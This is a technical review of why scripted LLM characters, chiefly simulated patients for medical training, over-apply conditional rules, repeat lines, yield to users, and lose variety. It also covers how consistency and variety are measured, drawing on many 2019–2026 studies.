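Some models can apply a condition but apply it too often. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model acts on something the user mentioned much earlier. For example, a user might say that a cello is in the boot of the taxi and later announce that they have arrived, and the model should then remind them of the cello. GPT-4o gave the necessary reminder in 63% of cases and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to high, in 98%. When the last message also contained an unrelated request, the figures were 22% and 92%. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, GPT-5.2 correctly gave no reminder only 44% of the time, compared with 83%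 for GPT-4o. The test used passing remarks rather than rules in a system prompt, but a model could similarly apply a character's conditional rules too often.

False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a rule. Suppose that a rule matches a share q of the questions, and that the model wrongly applies it to a share f of the others, which it would otherwise have answered correctly. As before, r is the chance that the model recognises a matching question and s is the chance of a mistake without the rule. The share of all replies that go wrong is then

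q(1 − r)s + (1 − q)f

Suppose a rule matches one question in ten, the model follows it on 95% of those questions, and 20% of the replies to them go wrong when the rule isn't followed. Without the rule, 2% of all replies would go wrong. With it, failures to follow the rule spoil only 0.1% of all replies, but misapplying it to other questions spoils some too. The rule therefore helps only if the model misapplies it to less than about 2.1% of those other questions. A rule for a rare question has to be very precise, because the model has so many chances to misapply it.

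Words that resemble the trigger are a likely cause of false alarms. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models on rules such as "if the note mentions the code word 'saffron', treat the case as urgent". Models with at least 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, followed these rules 85% to 96% of the time. On near misses, even a model with 27 billion parameters was right only 76% to 78% of the time. Accuracy was lowest, at 28% to 31%, for longer words that contained the code word, such as "velvetwood". These models make quick decisions and don't play characters, but a student who asks Mrs Hale whether she has a smoke alarm might similarly be told that she has never smoked.

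Recognising the condition seems to be a separate step even inside a single model. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave three small open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The models got at least 93% of the answers right. The researchers then copied the internal activity at one layer from one run into another and watched whether the answer changed:

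- From a run with a number that failed the test, activity copied at a middle layer almost always changed "dog" to "cat".
- From a run with the two animals swapped in the rule but a number that passed, activity from the same layer changed almost nothing.
- At later layers, activity from the run with the swapped animals did change the answer.

The middle layer therefore represented whether the condition was true, and the later layers represented the word to say. The researchers didn't find a similarly general mechanism for choosing the word. The rule was far simpler than "if the student asks about the pain", but the result suggests that a character can fail separately at recognizing the condition and at wording the response.

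Developers have started to train models for this skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exercises in which the model must apply a conditional instruction only when its condition is met. The exercises also include rules that a program can't score, which may narrow the gap between how well models follow countable rules and how well they follow instructions about manner.

### When the user contradicts the prompt

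A user can also say something that conflicts with the system prompt. Koo, Kim and Lim (2026), in *I Know, but I Don’t Know!*, tested this with a persona that described the user and not the model's character. The system prompt said, for example, that the user liked playing with dolls, and then the user said, "I don't like playing with dolls at all." The researchers counted how often the model held to the prompt, went along with the user, or wavered. If A and S are the shares of replies that adhered and gave in, their score is

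(1 + A − S) / 2

so 1 means that the model always held to the prompt and 0 that it always gave in. With a single message, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18, Mistral 7B 0.34, Llama 3.1 8B 0.49 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.52. As wavering was rare, these are close to the share of replies that held to the prompt.

The latest message mattered most. Every model followed the prompt more often when only an earlier part of the conversation contradicted it. Scores fell to between about 0.1 and 0.4 when both the earlier conversation and the latest message contradicted the prompt. Rephrasing the user's statement as a question ("You know I don't like playing with dolls, right?") made all four models more likely to follow the prompt.

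Giving in was arguably sensible here, because people know their own tastes and the prompt said only that the model "can refer to" the persona. With a character like Mrs Hale, the prompt is the authority on the facts. But a student can contradict it by saying "So the pain started last week", and a model that tends to favour the latest message may agree. The models tested are old and mostly small, so a designer should test a current one before adding a rule against such agreement.

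### What a persona costs

Adding a persona can make a model worse at following other instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had given the model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions had the same task and precise constraints, such as a number of sentences, a forbidden word or a closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns, and a program checked whether the responses met the constraints.

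When the models were given the role, the share of replies that met every constraint fell in all eight, by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama 3.3. Longer replies didn't explain the decline. Compliance fell most for constraints on the content of the reply and less for those on its outer format.

With the role, judges also found more expert depth and more complete procedures in most models' answers. Depth rose by almost 20 points in the four Qwen models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also became slightly worse at procedure. But models in a role also tended to add unsupported statistics, institutions and studies, mainly because they wrote more.

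These were professional roles for real tasks, and nobody has run the same comparison on a simulated patient. If the result carries over, a rich persona and a strict script may interfere with each other. Mrs Hale's line about the tight band is a constraint on content, the kind for which compliance dropped most. The more her prompt encourages the model to think and talk like a frightened retired secretary, the more likely the model may be to reword the line it was supposed to repeat exactly.

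## Why do follow-up questions get the same answer again?

Suppose the model does repeat the line exactly. The student asks Mrs Hale "Where does it hurt?", "What brings it on?" and "Is it worse at night?" All three questions are about the pain, so they match her first rule, and each time she replies, "It's like a tight band round my chest, doctor." The line answers the first question well enough. Her persona gives a better answer to the second: the pain came on while she was carrying shopping upstairs. The third needs a different reply, since the pain began this morning and she hasn't had it overnight yet.

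The model followed the prompt, so the rule alone can explain this repetition. But models also repeat themselves without a script, because they copy from the conversation and their training narrows what they write, so rewriting the rule may solve only part of the problem.

### One line for a whole topic

A condition usually names a topic, such as pain or refunds, so a follow-up question on the same topic triggers the same fixed line. A good answer would also depend on the exact question and on what the character has already said. If a patient has only 13 fixed lines and gets 27 questions, at least 14 of the replies must be repeats.

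*The Development of a Virtual World Problem-Based Learning Tutorial* describes a virtual patient in the online world Second Life that searched each question for keywords. The word "history" produced the patient's medical history, so a student who asked about the history of the pain, or about family history, would presumably have got the same reply.

A language model can tell such questions apart, and if it reads the rule loosely, it may drop the line where it doesn't fit. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which tended to guess what the designer meant. "Say exactly" could therefore cause more repetition on a model that follows instructions better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that prompts carried over from older models often specify too much, which can lead to "overly mechanical answers". Neither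 guide gives figures for these effects.

### Everything else gets the fallback

The student now asks Mrs Hale whether she lives alone, whether her parents had heart trouble and what tablets she takes. Her prompt covers none of this. If the model treats all three questions as outside her case, she answers "I don't know, doctor" each time. She might believably not know about her parents' hearts, but it is not believable that she doesn't know whether she lives alone.

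Each of her other rules covers one topic, while the fallback covers every topic the designer didn't think of, so it can easily become her most frequent line. If a fifth of the questions in a 27-question interview fall outside the script, she will use it five or six times.

Changing the kind of fallback doesn't solve this. *A Flexible Schema-Guided Dialogue Management Framework* (2022) describes SOPHIE, a virtual cancer patient. When the program couldn't interpret what the doctor said, SOPHIE either asked for clarification or gave a general reaction that moved the conversation on. The designers concluded that neither was good enough, because a request for clarification is frustrating after a long explanation, and a general reaction is wrong if the doctor has just asked a question, given important news or expressed sympathy.

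Statements can cause the same trouble as unexpected questions. The prompt in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* forbids the patient to repeat a closing line and tells it to wait for the next question after agreeing or acknowledging something. The model probably used the repeated line as an unofficial fallback whenever the doctor said something that didn't need an answer.

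### Spare lines run out

An obvious remedy is to write several lines for each rule. Suppose that Mrs Hale has five lines about her pain and the program picks one at random each time. Three questions produce three different lines only if the second pick differs from the first and the third differs from both. The probability of at least one repeat is therefore

1 − (5 × 4 × 3)/5³ = 0.52

If each answer is picked at random from five lines, the chance of at least one repeat is 0.81 with four questions and 0.96 with five. A program could avoid repeats until the sixth question by crossing off each line after use. A model that chooses from a list in its prompt has no such mechanism, although its context includes the lines it has already used.

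The model is also unlikely to choose evenly. If it picks line i with probability p_i, the chance that two independent picks are the same is

Σ_i p_i²

which *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls the collision probability. For five equally likely lines, it is 0.2. If the model picks a favourite 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, it doubles to 0.4, and the chance of a repeat within three questions rises from 0.52 to 0.76. The article uses this to show that training which concentrates a model's probability on a few answers guarantees a higher minimum rate of repetition. The proof assumes that each pick ignores the earlier ones. In a real conversation, the model might avoid a line it has used or be drawn back to it.

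Spare lines also leave the underlying fault in place. Five ways to describe tightness still don't tell the student what brings the pain on. For that, the designer needs a separate answer to each follow-up question, and the number of answers grows fast. Suppose that a case has 13 topics and that the student can follow up any answer in four ways, by asking where, when, how badly or what makes it worse. Each topic then needs one opening answer, 4 answers to the first follow-up, 16 to the second and 64 to the third:

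13 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 1,105

One more level would bring the total to 4,433. Many of these paths lead to the same fact, so the designer doesn't need 1,105 facts. But a line the character must say word for word has to fit the question before it, so one fact may need many such lines.

*Semantic Similarity To Improve Question Understanding in a Virtual Patient* (2019) reports about 1,500 hand-written rules for one virtual patient in a surgical emergency. Many of the rules dealt with different wordings of a question, abbreviated questions or what had been said earlier in the conversation, so the number of rules isn't the number of answers.

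### Copying from the conversation

The causes so far lie in the script. A model can also repeat a sentence simply because the sentence is already in its context.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this on a model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They put n copies of a sentence into the context and calculated the average probability that the model gave to the sentence's tokens when it came round again:

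P_n = (1/L) Σ_l p(x_l | n copies of the sentence, x_1 … x_(l−1))

Here x_l is the sentence's l-th token and L is the number of tokens in it. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. P_n rose with each further copy until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences to which the model had assigned a high probability at the start.

Each repetition makes the next one more probable, which creates a feedback loop. When Xu and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely token, it wrote one sentence about a lunar crater over and over. In the articles it had learned from, sentences are immediately repeated only about 0.02% of the time. Choosing tokens with some randomness helps, probably because it makes the model less likely to enter the loop and gives it chances to leave.

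Mrs Hale's line is in her system prompt before the student types anything. The context contains two copies after her first answer and three after her second. Xu and colleagues put their copies directly after one another, but the student's questions separate the copies of Mrs Hale's line.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to her situation in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then repeated other sentences, keeping only a few tokens the same in every copy and replacing the rest at random. These fixed tokens still reinforced each other. If two of them were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. If other tokens came between them, it rose to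 about 0.2, regardless of the distance. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 65 billion parameters.

Mrs Hale may therefore repeat an earlier answer even when the question has changed. She might also repeat only part of a line, such as "It's like a …, doctor" with a different word in the middle each time.

Yan and colleagues argue that the same tendency helps a model learn to give answers in the form its examples show. It may also be why one line in character makes the next more likely to be in character. But it can make a model miss the point of a question. When the examples had repeatedly paired "Answer:" with "True", the largest LLaMA model also answered "True" when asked whether a report of falling revenue was good news. The examples apparently outweighed the word "decreased", much as the tight band outweighs "at night".

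#### How a model copies

Part of this copying has a known mechanism. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two kinds of head together continue the sequence A B C A B:

1. A head in an early layer adds information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now carries a trace of the B before it.
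2. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the position that carries a trace of B.
3. That position holds C, so the head makes C more likely as the next token.

If Mrs Hale's reply has reached "like a tight", the heads match it to the earlier "like a tight band" and make "band" more likely. Researchers established this by disabling heads in a small model, which made it worse at learning from its context. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

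It is less clear why models learn to copy so readily. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. Names and technical terms recur, so copying is often a good prediction. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, contrasts explanations like this one, based on the training text, with those based on circuits in the trained network. Vera Zúñiga started 17 models from random pairs of tokens and followed the most likely continuation. Pythia models often ended up repeating a single token forever, but GPT-Neo models trained on the same text didn't.

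So something besides the training text matters, but the experiment doesn't identify it. The experiment is also weak evidence about conversations, because it gave the models only two tokens of context at a time, and adding nine more tokens at the start could change the result.

### Do newer models still copy themselves?

The measurements by Xu, Yan and colleagues come from models that are now at least three years old. The best evidence on a newer model comes from Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They took 150 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-5.2 write new replies, and used a judge model to find replies that relied too heavily on earlier ones. The judge flagged 14.3% of 729 replies, and 39% of the conversations contained at least one flagged reply. Most often, the model continued the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had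 asked for something else. In one example from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the user asked for a reflection on some code and got another version of the code.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and none of the 96 flagged cases they retested still had the fault. Some types of fault are almost bound to disappear in this test, because a model can't carry over code that is no longer there. But the test does rule out conversation length as the cause. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for having written "unrelated garbage text" earlier, so it apparently treated the inserted text as its own.

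*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) offers an explanation. Each reply contains the model's interpretation of the request at that moment, and the interpretation stays in the context after the user has added details that should change it. If U stands for the user's messages and A for the model's earlier replies, then on average

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

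In her first reply, Mrs Hale takes the student's question to be about what the pain feels like. With that reply in the context, the model may interpret the next question the same way. The inequality holds on average across tasks that users explain bit by bit. It can't hold for every conversation, because a character with no record of its own answers could easily contradict them.

Newer models can also still loop within a single reply. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to cause this, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% with its reasoning mode on. Claude never looped on two ordinary sets of exam questions. A higher temperature reduced the loops but didn't eliminate them. In loops made of sentences, the model restated the same ideas in different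 words before it began to repeat the exact wording. A designer who searches a character's transcripts only for identical sentences could miss that early stage.

None of these experiments involved a scripted character. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models talked to each other without instructions, and many of their conversations became repetitive, with both models continuing the repetition once it had started. A human student would probably break such a loop by complaining or changing the subject, but a simulated student used to test Mrs Hale might not.

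### The chat format

Before a conversation reaches the model, software normally adds markers, together called the chat template, that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the template itself makes a model's replies more alike.

They tested five small models on nine tasks, which included answering questions, finishing stories and recommending books. The temperature was 1 throughout. For most tasks, each model wrote ten replies to each of 512 prompts, and the researchers scored how far apart the replies were in meaning. For news, travel and books, each model wrote 1,024 replies to one request, and the score was the entropy of the topics, places or titles:

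H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of replies that named item i. Entropy is 0 if every reply names the same item, and it rises as the replies spread over more items.

Without the template, scores were higher in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the score on one set of stories doubled from 0.19 to 0.38, and the entropy of its book recommendations rose from 1.5 to 4.0. According to the article, entropy is scaled to a maximum of 1, but both entropy figures exceed that, so they are useful only for comparison.

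To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues removed it in stages:

| Version of the prompt | What the model received | Variety of its replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full template | Standard markers and role names | Lowest |
| Fake template | The same layout with meaningless markers | Slightly higher |
| Minimal dialogue | Only the plain words "user" and "assistant" | Higher, but well below the bare request |
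| Bare request | The task and nothing else | Highest |

Even two plain role names reduced variety, so the special markers can't be the whole cause. Yun and colleagues suggest that instruction training teaches a model to associate the layout of a dialogue with a narrow style of answer. They found that the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of a reply was lower with the template, especially near the start, which means the model was settling on a direction early. Raising the temperature increased variety in both cases but helped much less with the template, and telling the model to be creative closed the gap on only a few tasks.

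Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found a similar effect in fourteen models, many of them newer. With the template, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly wrote that it was a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also called it a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. But when Kwon and Zou gave models vague openings such as "Actually," with no template, 1.9% of DeepSeek's outputs and 10.3% of Qwen's broke down into endless repetition. Removing the template can apparently make replies differ more from one another but also make each one more likely to loop.

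These results are only indirect evidence about Mrs Hale, because the models wrote separate replies to the same request and never held a conversation. The experiments suggest that two students may meet very similar versions of her, but they didn't test whether one student will hear the same sentence twice. Her designer also can't drop the format, because the model uses it to distinguish the student's words from hers.

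Training also makes replies less varied, and changing the format may not undo this. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), models wrote less varied stories after being trained to follow instructions, and larger models usually did worse than smaller ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the Olmo 3 model through each stage of training. By the end, the two versions had kept only 38% and 34% of their original variety in meaning, although the variety of their vocabulary had stayed the same or increased.

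Karouzos and colleagues stopped one version from writing out its reasoning before it answered, but the variety didn't return, so they attribute the loss to the trained model itself. They kept the chat markers, so their findings don't contradict *The Price of Format*. Their findings also suggest that Mrs Hale could stop repeating her wording and still add very few new ideas.

### When a person would repeat it too

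People repeat themselves too. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) labelled what each reply did in emotional support conversations, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating a feeling. When human supporters did one of these things, they did it again in their next reply 27% of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did so between 50% and 56% of the time.

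The models gave advice in most of their replies, so some of that repetition would occur by chance. But they were also much more likely to use an approach if they had just used it, while the humans were hardly more likely to do so. The people seeking support differed between the two groups, and these models are now old, so the exact gap may not hold today.

Repetition is harmful mainly because it leaves a new question unanswered. *ToolTurns* (2026) uses a program to catch such faults in simulated users, who talk to an AI agent in tests. The program flags users who repeat information, fail to answer a question or do nothing to advance the task. It also flags "templating", in which a user reuses a sentence and swaps only the key term. Mrs Hale would be templating if she said that the pain was like a tight band on the stairs, then like a tight band at night. The student still wouldn't learn whether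 climbing the stairs brings the pain on.

If the student asks again where it hurts, Mrs Hale should name the same place. Doctors sometimes repeat a question to check a patient's story, and a patient who moved the pain to her stomach for variety would mislead them. A real patient would probably notice the repetition and say something like "Round my chest, doctor, same as I told you."

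## How are consistency and variety measured, and does one cost the other?

A character can stay consistent without repeating itself exactly by giving an old fact in new words, as Mrs Hale does when she says, "Round my chest, doctor, same as I told you." Researchers usually score consistency and variety separately, so a bad character can do well on either. It may avoid contradicting itself by answering everything with the same sentence, or use a wide vocabulary while changing its story every time.

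Consistency rules out variety by definition when a character's wording has to stay the same. A character that only has to keep its facts the same can still vary its replies, although it has more chances to get a fact wrong if it keeps offering new ones.

### Measuring consistency

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures of consistency for simulated patients, students and chat partners. Each uses a judge J that compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not.

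Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the prompt. For a prompt P and replies r_1 to r_T, it is

(1/T) Σ_t J(P, r_t)

Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with all the earlier ones:

1/(T − 1) Σ_(t≥2) min_(i<t) J(r_i, r_t)

The minimum means that a reply scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier reply.

Q&A consistency checks whether the character's answers about itself stay stable. A model writes K questions about the persona, such as whether a patient with social anxiety likes crowds. After every turn t, it infers the answers â_(t,k) from the conversation so far, and the judge compares them with the answers a_k that follow from the persona:

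1/(TK) Σ_t Σ_k J(a_k, â_(t,k))

This can catch a patient who warms to parties little by little, even if no single line openly contradicts another.

The two scores can differ widely. In open-ended conversations, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency, which means its lines agreed with each other but often didn't fit the character described in the prompt.

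Mrs Hale would also score lower on line-to-line consistency for following her smoking rule, because her admission contradicts her earlier denial. A judge that reads her whole prompt should accept both answers. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may penalise a character for changing its mind with good reason.

### Who does the judging?

Many older studies detected contradictions with a natural language inference classifier, a model that labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Newer studies mostly have a large language model judge from written instructions.

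Abdulhai and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge consistency and compared its judgements with those of thirty people. The people rated snippets of dialogue from 1 to 6, and ratings of 4 or more counted as consistent. The article's tables show that the model agreed with people on 80% of judgements and people agreed with each other on 73%, but its text gives 77% and 69%. Either way, people often disagree about what is consistent, so agreement with them is limited evidence that the model judges well. For Q&A consistency in casual chat, the model and the people agreed only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

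A judge that compares replies in pairs can also miss a contradiction spread over several of them. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a character who names a spouse, later says this person died in 2004, and then dates the wedding to 2018. The contradiction appears only when all three replies are considered together, so the paper's judge compares each reply with everything the character has said before.

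Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of model judges, especially ones with vague instructions. They cite an earlier study of simulated patients in which the judge's scores and the experts' ratings showed opposite trends. Their own benchmark, *PSI-Bench*, instead compares simulated patients with human ones on specific features, such as reply length and vocabulary. Its rankings agreed closely with the preferences of 20 mental health professionals (kappa = 0.82).

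### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety, distinct-n, is a ratio:

distinct-n = different sequences of n words / all sequences of n words

Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of adjacent words. Both tend to fall as a text gets longer, because words like "the" and "I" recur, so a talkative character can score worse than a terse one with a smaller vocabulary.

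The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) reduces this problem. A program goes through the text until the ratio of different words to total words has dropped to 0.72, records how many words that took, and starts counting again. The score is the average length of these stretches.

Other measures compare one reply with another. Overlap is the share of words or word pairs that two replies have in common. For distance in meaning, a model first turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

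cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 1 minus this value, so it is 0 for two identical replies.

These measures can give different results for the same conversation. In the emotional support conversations that Zhan and colleagues studied, the models' consecutive replies shared at least four times as many word pairs as the human supporters' did. But both scored about 0.86 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Neither measure detected that the models tended to give advice in reply after reply.

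### Three versions of Mrs Hale

Suppose that the student asks Mrs Hale what the pain is like, what brings it on and when it started. One version of her says "It's like a tight band, doctor" all three times. Another gives three true answers:

- "It's like a tight band, doctor."
- "It came on carrying shopping upstairs."
- "It only started this morning, doctor."

A third version gives the same first two answers but ends with "It only started last week, doctor." Every answer has six words.

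| | Same sentence three times | Three true answers | Last answer false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words / all words | 6/18 = 0.33 | 16/18 = 0.89 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| Different word pairs / all word pairs | 5/15 = 0.33 | 15/15 = 1 | 15/15 = 1 |
| Replies that contradict her case | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Replies that contradict an earlier reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions answered correctly | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The Mrs Hale who never changes her answer gets a perfect score for both prompt-to-line and line-to-line consistency, but the student learns only one fact from three questions. Her low variety shows up in her MTLD, which is 9 because the share of different words falls below 0.72 at the ninth word.

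Only a comparison with her case reveals that the answer is false. The answer doesn't lower variety, and it doesn't affect line-to-line consistency, because she hasn't given a date before. Measuring distance in meaning probably wouldn't catch the mistake either, since "It only started this morning" and "It only started last week" are about the same subject and share most of their words.

Kim and colleagues have a partial remedy for the character that never changes its answer. They multiply and average two shares, so that a character needs both to do well: N, the share of replies that don't contradict earlier ones, and C, the share of turns with a substantive answer. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

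2CN / (C + N)

If the judge counts the two misplaced "tight band" answers as unresponsive, C is 1/3, N is 1 and the score is 0.5. The Mrs Hale with the false date still scores 1, because this test covers only the conversation, not the persona.

Kim and colleagues put 50 questions to each of 63 people and to characters from eight AI systems, and many of the questions built on earlier answers. One system, a model that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained to be consistent, scored 0.96 for avoiding contradictions, slightly above the human average of 0.94. But it often gave irrelevant replies, so only 20% of its turns counted as substantive, compared with 86% for people. Its score on the two measures combined was 0.31, while the human average was 0.90.

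At the end, the questioner repeated ten questions about the person's background. People fell slightly short of a perfect score because some replied "I already answered that" and the judge marked this as inconsistent. So a character can lose points for a natural reply to a repeated question, but not for repeating its earlier answer word for word.

### Facts, manner and wording

A character can be consistent in its facts, its manner or its wording. Mrs Hale is consistent in her facts if she always says the pain began this morning, in her manner if she stays polite and a little frightened, and in her wording if she keeps using the same sentence. A scripted reply fixes all three, but the facts and manner can stay the same while the wording changes.

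Kim and colleagues measure only facts and leave out speaking style, because people naturally change their tone with the situation. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) makes a similar point about manner: "Consistency is not invariance." It draws on the idea from personality psychology that a stable character has a steady pattern of responses to different situations. A warm character should treat a grieving person differently from someone planning a trip.

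Brennan and Cheong ran 17 characters on the same model. All answered checkable questions correctly, but their tone and humour differed sharply. A sceptical and an earnest character gave much the same advice about a friend's weak novel, though the sceptic added a condition for when to have a harder conversation. These case studies show that a model can change the delivery and keep the facts, but because they compare different characters, they don't test whether one character can do this through a whole conversation.

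Some measures of manner reward repeated wording. *Persistent Personas?*, for example, treated the loss of phrases like Gaston's "Magnificent" as a sign of drift. If Gaston boasted in new words every time, he would seem to be drifting, and the conflict between consistency and variety would come from the measure.

### The same question in other words

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested the consistency of facts directly. To compare an AI doctor with human physicians, they needed a simulated patient whose story wouldn't change with the wording of a question. The patient answered from the history in real hospital notes and had to say "I don't know" when the notes didn't cover something. They don't describe giving the patient any prepared lines.

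The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers took ten consultations for each of eight diseases from each of three groups: the AI doctor, board-certified physicians and a team of mixed experience.
2. In each consultation, they picked a question from each quarter of the conversation.
3. A language model rephrased the question without changing its meaning.
4. A fresh copy of the patient received the conversation up to that point and answered the rephrased question.
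5. A physician compared the new answer with the original one, and both answers with the notes.

In 622 pairs of answers, the content matched 99.4% of the time. The original answers agreed with the notes in 99.3% of cases, and the new answers did in 99.1%. A model judge gave slightly lower figures, between 97.8% and 98.9%. These percentages exclude replies with no medical content.

This is good evidence that a character can keep its facts consistent without a scripted answer for each question. But the researchers didn't measure wording, so the patient may have used nearly the same sentence both times. The copy also answered only one question, so the test doesn't show how often a patient repeats itself within a conversation. Ferber and colleagues also note that their patient's answers may be more orderly than those of real people in an emergency department.

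### How varied are human patients?

A measure of variety doesn't show how much is enough. One way to find out is to compare a simulated patient with a person playing the same part.

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, did this with 21 transcripts of actors playing patients with respiratory illnesses. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a profile of each patient and then the clinician's original lines, one at a time. Each model answered the same 1,095 lines as the actors, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

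The actors used a less varied vocabulary than any of the models did. They averaged 12.9 words a turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this length, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 words and Mixtral 8x7B almost 90. The actors also used more interjections and fillers than every model, which may partly explain their less varied vocabulary, since people tend to repeat the same few fillers.

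The language models also kept closer to the clinician's words than the actors did. Asked "Does the pain get worse when you climb stairs?", a language model might reply, "Yes, the pain gets worse when I climb stairs," where a person would say, "Oh, much worse." The researchers measured this as the cosine similarity between each clinician's line and the reply. With one embedding model, the actors averaged 0.60 and the language models between 0.67 and 0.73. A second embedding model gave higher scores, but every language model again scored above the actors.

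Changing the temperature had little effect on similarity in meaning or on grammar. The study covers only one kind of case, and the clinician's next line always responded to what the actor had said, so the models couldn't influence the conversation. Nobody has checked whether clinicians find the patients with human-like scores more realistic.

Hoang and colleagues compared simulated patients with depression to people in crowd-sourced and acted conversations about depression. They tested seven models, each with two ways of building the patient. The simulated patients used a more varied vocabulary than the people did, and the amount of variety differed less from one simulated patient to another. People with depression often repeat words and ideas, so a simulated patient that never repeats a phrase may be out of character.

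A varied vocabulary doesn't guarantee varied content. The 2025 article *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* found that each model's turns in group chats were closer to one another in meaning than people's turns were. The chats weren't medical, so this may not apply to simulated patients, but the result fits the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that training can narrow a model's range of meanings and leave its vocabulary intact.

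People aren't perfectly consistent or varied. In the human conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) used for comparison, a third of users' turns only repeated information they had already given. A model judge in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) gave human conversations 5.2 out of 10 for consistency. A designer who wants a realistic simulated patient should therefore aim for the human range of consistency and variety. Patients simulated for exams are an exception because every student needs to get the same facts.

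### When does variety cost consistency?

Few studies measure both consistency and variety on the same characters. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) come close in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*. They trained models on 400 personas from a collection of casual conversations, then tested how often each model picked the persona's answer to a question and how varied its free writing was.

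| Method | Picked the persona's answer | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 10.3% | 0.382 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 99.9% | 0.280 |
| PSP, an earlier persona method | 99.8% | 0.109 |
| Prefix + SBERT, a simpler relative of QuirkyMind | 99.6% | 0.137 |
| QuirkyMind, the researchers' own method | 97.6% | 0.522 |

QuirkyMind lost about two percentage points of accuracy but gained much more variety, a trade-off Chu and colleagues consider worthwhile. However, the most accurate method was also more varied than the next two, so higher accuracy doesn't always mean less variety. Accuracy and variety were also measured on different tasks, so the results don't show whether the more varied texts contained more mistakes. Chu and colleagues warn that some variety is "spurious", meaning that the words change without expressing the persona any better.

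A training method in *Score Before You Speak* (2025) raised people's ratings of persona consistency from 2.58 to 2.86 out of 3, but its larger models trailed rival methods only on variety. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026), by contrast, ten agents playing a concert audience used more varied word pairs and repeated fewer messages word for word when each had a persona. Some of that variety must come from differences between the ten personas, so the result doesn't show that any one agent became less repetitive.

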